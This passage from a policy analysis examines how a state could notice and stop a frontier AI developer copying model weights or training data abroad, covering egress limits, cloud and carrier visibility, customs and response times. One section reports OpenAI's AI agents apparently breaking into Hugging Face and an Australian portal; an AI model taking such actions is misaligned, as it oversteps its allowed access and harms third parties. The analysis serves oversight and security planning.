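| Customs | Drives, and their declared value and recipient | Encrypted contents; anything sent over a network | Other agencies of the same state |
| Destination | Arriving data or drives; its customer; power use | Often, whether another state has forbidden the copy | Its own government, if local law requires it |

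### The developer's security team

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls that protect the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) details the main ones. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Software collects security logs in one place and alerts staff to suspicious activity.

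The most direct control on copying is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. Because weights are large, a low limit would make stealing them slow, which could give security systems time to spot the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network.

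The limit a developer needs depends on the size of the load, S, and the time, T, that it wants a copy to take:

limit = 8S ÷ T

| Load | Limit that makes a copy take one day | Limit that makes it take one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB (compact weights) | 144 Mbps | 21 Mbps |
| 39 TB (checkpoint, 2.8 trillion parameters) | 3.6 Gbps | 0.5 Gbps |
| 140 TB (checkpoint, 10 trillion parameters) | 13 Gbps | 1.9 Gbps |
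| 1 PB (data archive) | 93 Gbps | 13 Gbps |
| 5 PB (larger data archive) | 463 Gbps | 66 Gbps |

The limit has to be lower than the speed of many home internet connections to give the security team a week to notice someone taking the compact weights.

Experts disagree about whether such rate limits are practical. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing model weights. Some called rate limits an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

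Both sides could be right about different systems. Suppose a developer's models write a trillion tokens a day for customers. At four bytes of text per token, that is 4 TB a day, or an average of 370 Mbps. Split evenly across 100 clusters, it is about 4 Mbps each, well under a 21 Mbps limit. Reinforcement learning spread over several sites is much harder to fit under a limit, because the training cluster has to send out the weights. The 22 GB update in Fireworks AI's example would take over two hours at 21 Mbps. A developer that trains this way would need a higher limit on those links and some other way to monitor them.

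Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. RAND's highest security level requires something similar for weights that are not in production use, and would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. In 2024, RAND considered that level unattainable. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that after early discussions it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows its work, though without matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The public roadmap does not give the current egress limits, and Anthropic removes some details from it to avoid helping attackers.

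All these measures are aimed at theft. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) mentions a similar, growing worry in Washington about insiders at AI companies. Anthropic's 2025 report covers ordinary employees but not "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. A copy ordered by the company's leaders is even further from what the controls are meant to stop. The request would come with a valid reason and a second approval, and the logs would record it as an authorised transfer.

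Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. A smaller group makes theft harder, but it probably also means fewer employees would find out about a copy their managers had ordered.

Reporting duties mostly concern theft as well. Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows 15 days for most incidents and covers unauthorised access to weights only if someone dies or is injured. An authorised copy is neither a breach nor unauthorised access. Even for a theft, a prepared team needs less than five days to copy any of the reference loads.

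Anthropic's plans could give a state a better source of information. By January 2027 the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of theft and of worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. An inspector with access to complete records could also find a copy made on orders. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and planned to publish a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on the access they need. Evaluators who could read storage and network logs might notice a large copy, but their main job is to assess models, and they would need a clear duty to report it.

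### How the copy compares with ordinary traffic

An alarm based on volume works only if the copy stands out from what the developer normally sends. Developers do not publish their outbound traffic, so the next table assumes three levels. The lowest is the 4 TB of text a day from the example above. The middle level adds 34 TB for a daily checkpoint sent to a foreign site. That is the 39 TB checkpoint of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model minus its 16-bit working copy of the weights. The highest level, 200 TB a day, assumes that the software streams each token to the customer in its own message of about 200 bytes. For each level, the table shows how long the developer's normal traffic would take to add up to the size of the copy.

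| Load | 4 TB a day | 38 TB a day | 200 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB | 9 hours | 1 hour | 11 minutes |
| 39 TB | 10 days | 1 day | 5 hours |
| 140 TB | 35 days | 4 days | 17 hours |
| 1 PB | 250 days | 26 days | 5 days |
| 5 PB | 3.4 years | 132 days | 25 days |

The compact weights would be hard to spot in a daily total at any of the three levels, while both archives would be obvious at all three. The checkpoints would be easier to spot than the weights but harder than the archives. If a developer already sends a checkpoint abroad every day, one more would look like a routine transfer.

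Daily totals are a crude measure, though. Even 200 TB a day averages only 18.5 Gbps, so a copy at 100 Gbps would raise the outbound rate more than sixfold while it lasted. The copy would also go from a storage system to one site, whereas answers go to millions of customers. Anthropic said that setting up its egress limits forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to problems. A state that relied on volume alarms would need a similar understanding of data flows, including any routine copying to other countries.

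A standing copy abroad is the hardest case for an alarm to catch. The files have been crossing the border for months with everyone's approval, so nothing unusual happens when the order arrives. Officials can learn of the copy only by asking beforehand which files the developer sends abroad, how often, and who holds the keys.

### Cloud and data center operators

A cloud company knows how much data each customer sends out of a region, because it charges for the transfer. But the charge is unlikely to attract attention, because at the prices given earlier, copying 1 PB between Amazon's regions costs about as much as renting 10,000 GPUs for an hour. If the customer encrypts the files, the company cannot tell whether they contain a checkpoint.

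Operators also keep logs. Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to have audit logs and approval controls for access to model deployments. It intends these to protect the weights from outsiders and the host's own staff, but the logs would be equally useful to a state that could order the host to preserve and hand them over. Where the developer owns the machines and only rents the building, the operator sees much less. It knows the power use, the visitors, the deliveries and the cables entering the site.

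In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents cloud companies from volunteering customer records to the government, except in emergencies such as a danger to life. Investigators therefore need a subpoena or a court order, and they must already suspect something to ask for one. EU cybersecurity rules require cloud companies to send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, but a customer moving its own files is not an incident.

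A government could require cloud companies to report large copies leaving the country. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. A rule about copies could name a developer's accounts and require an immediate report when, say, more than 1 TB leaves the country in a day from storage that holds checkpoints. That threshold is low enough to catch compact weights. Routine copies would also trigger reports, so the operator would need a list of expected transfers to compare against.

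This does not work when the operator and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centers and owns some of the cables between them, and other large developers run at least part of their own infrastructure. In those cases, the state would need an inspector on site or a direct feed from the equipment. Routers already count the bytes that pass through each port, and an inspector can read those counters without seeing any of the developer's data.

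### Carriers and signals intelligence

A carrier that handles ordinary internet traffic can record the addresses at each end, the volume and the time. For a leased circuit, it knows the two ends and the capacity but may not measure the traffic. Its engineers look for faults, congestion and attacks, so whether they notice a large copy depends on how busy their network is. SLAC's petabyte test made up a third of all traffic on its research network, but would use only about 0.03% of the design capacity of Google's Dunant cable. Carriers face the same kind of limits as cloud companies on volunteering customer records.

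Intelligence agencies can tap cables without asking the carrier's customers. In 2013 The Guardian reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that Britain's GCHQ tapped cables and stored the content of their traffic for three days and records about the traffic for 30 days. Such records could reveal a large flow between a developer's two sites even if the agency could not read it. But the system first discarded bulky, low-value traffic such as peer-to-peer downloads, which suggests that its designers were not much interested in large file transfers. The account is more than a decade old, and agencies say little about what they can do now.

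Intelligence agencies also face legal limits when they watch their own country's companies. US agencies generally need a court order to target an American company's communications. Foreign agencies don't need one, so another country might be the first to see a copy leaving the United States. Its government might then tell no one, to protect the source.

### Customs

Customs officers can see a drive, but they cannot read its files if the owner has encrypted them. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), officers can search devices, including disks, drives and tapes, carried by people entering or leaving the country. An officer needs no suspicion for a basic search, which involves looking through the stored files. An advanced search, in which the officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents, requires a manager's approval and either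 reasonable suspicion that someone has broken a law the agency enforces or a national security concern.

Basic and advanced device searches are both rare at the US border. Officers searched 52,080 devices between October 2025 and June 2026, about a third more than in the same months a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Device searches at US border rise by more than 32%* (2026), which cites the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Only 4,564 of those searches were advanced. The yearly total has risen since at least fiscal 2023, when it was 41,767, according to Mondaq's *Navigating US Border Searches Of Electronic Devices*. In fiscal 2025 it reached about 55,400, while 419 million travellers entered the country, or roughly one search for every 7,600 people. UA.News describes these as searches of people entering, so the figures are little guide to how often officers search people leaving.

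Border officers who cannot open a device can generally keep it for up to five days, and longer with approval, according to National Law Review's *CBP Electronic Device Searches at the Border* (2026). Carrying the drives takes about three days by the earlier estimate, so a five-day hold would more than double the trip. This power helps if officials already know whom to stop, but it is nearly useless for finding an unknown shipment.

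Freight leaves more of a record. US exporters must file an electronic declaration when the goods under one commodity code are worth more than $2,500, and for air freight they must file it at least two hours before departure. A single 245 TB drive is worth far more than $2,500. The rule also covers goods that travellers carry. It exempts tools of the trade that their owner brings back within a year, but this would not cover drives meant to stay in a foreign data center. The EU generally requires a full export declaration for commercial goods worth more than €1,000.

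These forms list the sender, the recipient, the type of goods and their value, but not the data, so 21 drives containing a 5 PB archive look the same on paper as 21 empty ones. Most large trading countries charge no duty on storage drives, so customs has little financial reason to look more closely. But a government that was already watching a developer could have its system flag that company's declarations, and would then get at least two hours' warning. It would get no such warning of a copy sent over a network, because US declaration rules exclude electronic transmissions.

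An officer who found a developer's weights would also need a rule that the shipment broke. Such a rule existed for a time. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes it as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule required a licence for every destination, with some exceptions. A developer that applied for a licence would have told the government about the copy before making it.

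The department never enforced that rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A new rule ended the control on weights on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). An officer would now probably need a specific order, such as one halting the project, to treat the weights as contraband, unless the destination is under an embargo.

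Since September 2022, companies in China have had to pass a government security assessment before exporting any data that the state classifies as important. The regulator normally has 45 working days to decide. A rule like this makes a legal copy slow and visible, but it does not help the state detect a company that ignores it.

### The destination

The foreign site's operator sees the drives or the traffic arrive and knows who its customer is. If the developer owns the site, there is no separate operator to notice.

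The press made the Malaysian shipments public. Huang and Lin's article appeared on 12 June 2025, about three months after the engineers landed and 11 months after the company first used the data center. The engineers had already gone home with the results. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 18 June that it was verifying the reports. According to Fortune, it added that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions, that circumventing export controls was illegal, and that Malaysia would help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods. Huang and Lin note that several layers of intermediaries usually separate Chinese users from the American chipmakers, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has broken US rules.

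Governments have since started to demand more information from data centers. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters should keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. If each of the 300 servers in the Malaysian case had eight chips of that class, the company was renting 2,400, more than three times the threshold.

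The rule concerns who uses the chips, so it would not require a data center to report the files a customer brings. It also would not affect an American developer that copied its own model to a site abroad. Malaysia's trade minister also said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Power figures can reveal a large training run, since 10,000 GPUs draw about 15 MW or more, but only after the copy has arrived and the run has started. A few servers running a finished model would not be noticeable in a large site's total.

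### How long noticing has taken

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how quickly a frontier developer notices what its own systems are doing. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). In the other incident, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian portal in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August.

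Neither incident was a bulk copy. An intrusion can involve very little traffic, whereas a checkpoint leaving at 100 Gbps would be one of the largest flows on most company networks. A developer with good alarms on traffic volume would probably notice an unapproved copy in much less than a week. But OpenAI had its own logs and strong reasons to check them, and an outsider still announced the attack first. A government that depends on developers to report what leaves their networks should expect at least some similar delays.

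Governments can decide quickly when someone brings them evidence. The order against two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 followed research by outsiders, according to Ma (2026), who cites a cybersecurity executive who saw the findings. Anthropic disabled both models late that evening (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. It also notes that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. After the department lifted the order, the models returned with extra safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Acting within hours means acting on incomplete evidence, and officials may find that harder to justify when the order would stop a company's transfers instead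 of a product.

The speed of the June order is also a best case because the company obeyed. If a developer were copying files in defiance of an order, officials would have to get the operator or the carrier to cut the connection.

### Response time against copying time

A state can stop a copy only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < copying time

The next table shows which loads would already have arrived, each sent on its own, after different total response times.

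| Total response time | Already copied at 10 Gbps | Already copied at 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | Compact weights |
| 1 hour | Compact weights | Compact weights, 39 TB checkpoint |
| 1 day | Compact weights, 39 TB checkpoint | All except the 5 PB archive |
| 1 week | Compact weights, both checkpoints | All |
| 2 months | All | All |

At 100 Gbps, the compact weights take two minutes to copy, so nobody can stop the transfer once it has begun. The options are to limit the link's speed beforehand or to assume that a copy exists abroad. An automatic cut-off would work for a checkpoint. If it took five minutes to trigger, 3.75 TB would get out, which is about a tenth of the smaller checkpoint and not enough to resume pretraining.

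People respond much more slowly. Suppose an alert arrives in five minutes, officials take four hours to decide, and the operator cuts the link an hour later. At 100 Gbps, about 230 TB would have left by then, which is more than either checkpoint but less than a quarter of the 1 PB archive. At 10 Gbps, only 23 TB would have left, which is less than even the smaller checkpoint. To respond faster, officials would have to decide in advance on matters such as who may cut a link and how much traffic justifies it. An order to halt training could also include an immediate freeze on outbound transfers, which the operator would enforce.

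If the copy travels on drives, officials have longer to notice it but less time to act alone. Writing a checkpoint to a drive takes hours, during which an on-site inspector could see the load on the storage system. Customs then has from the declaration until take-off to intervene. After the plane leaves, the home state has to ask the destination country to hold the drives.

An unprepared developer gives the earliest warning because it has to involve more people to find files, get legal advice, raise its cloud account limits or order a circuit. Huang and Lin learned about the Malaysian plans partly from people involved in them, and employees may be the most likely source for a government too. California's 2025 law protects some staff who report serious risks or violations to the authorities, but it is not clear that copying files abroad would count as either. An order to halt could settle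 this by explicitly forbidding the copy and naming an office where employees can report it.
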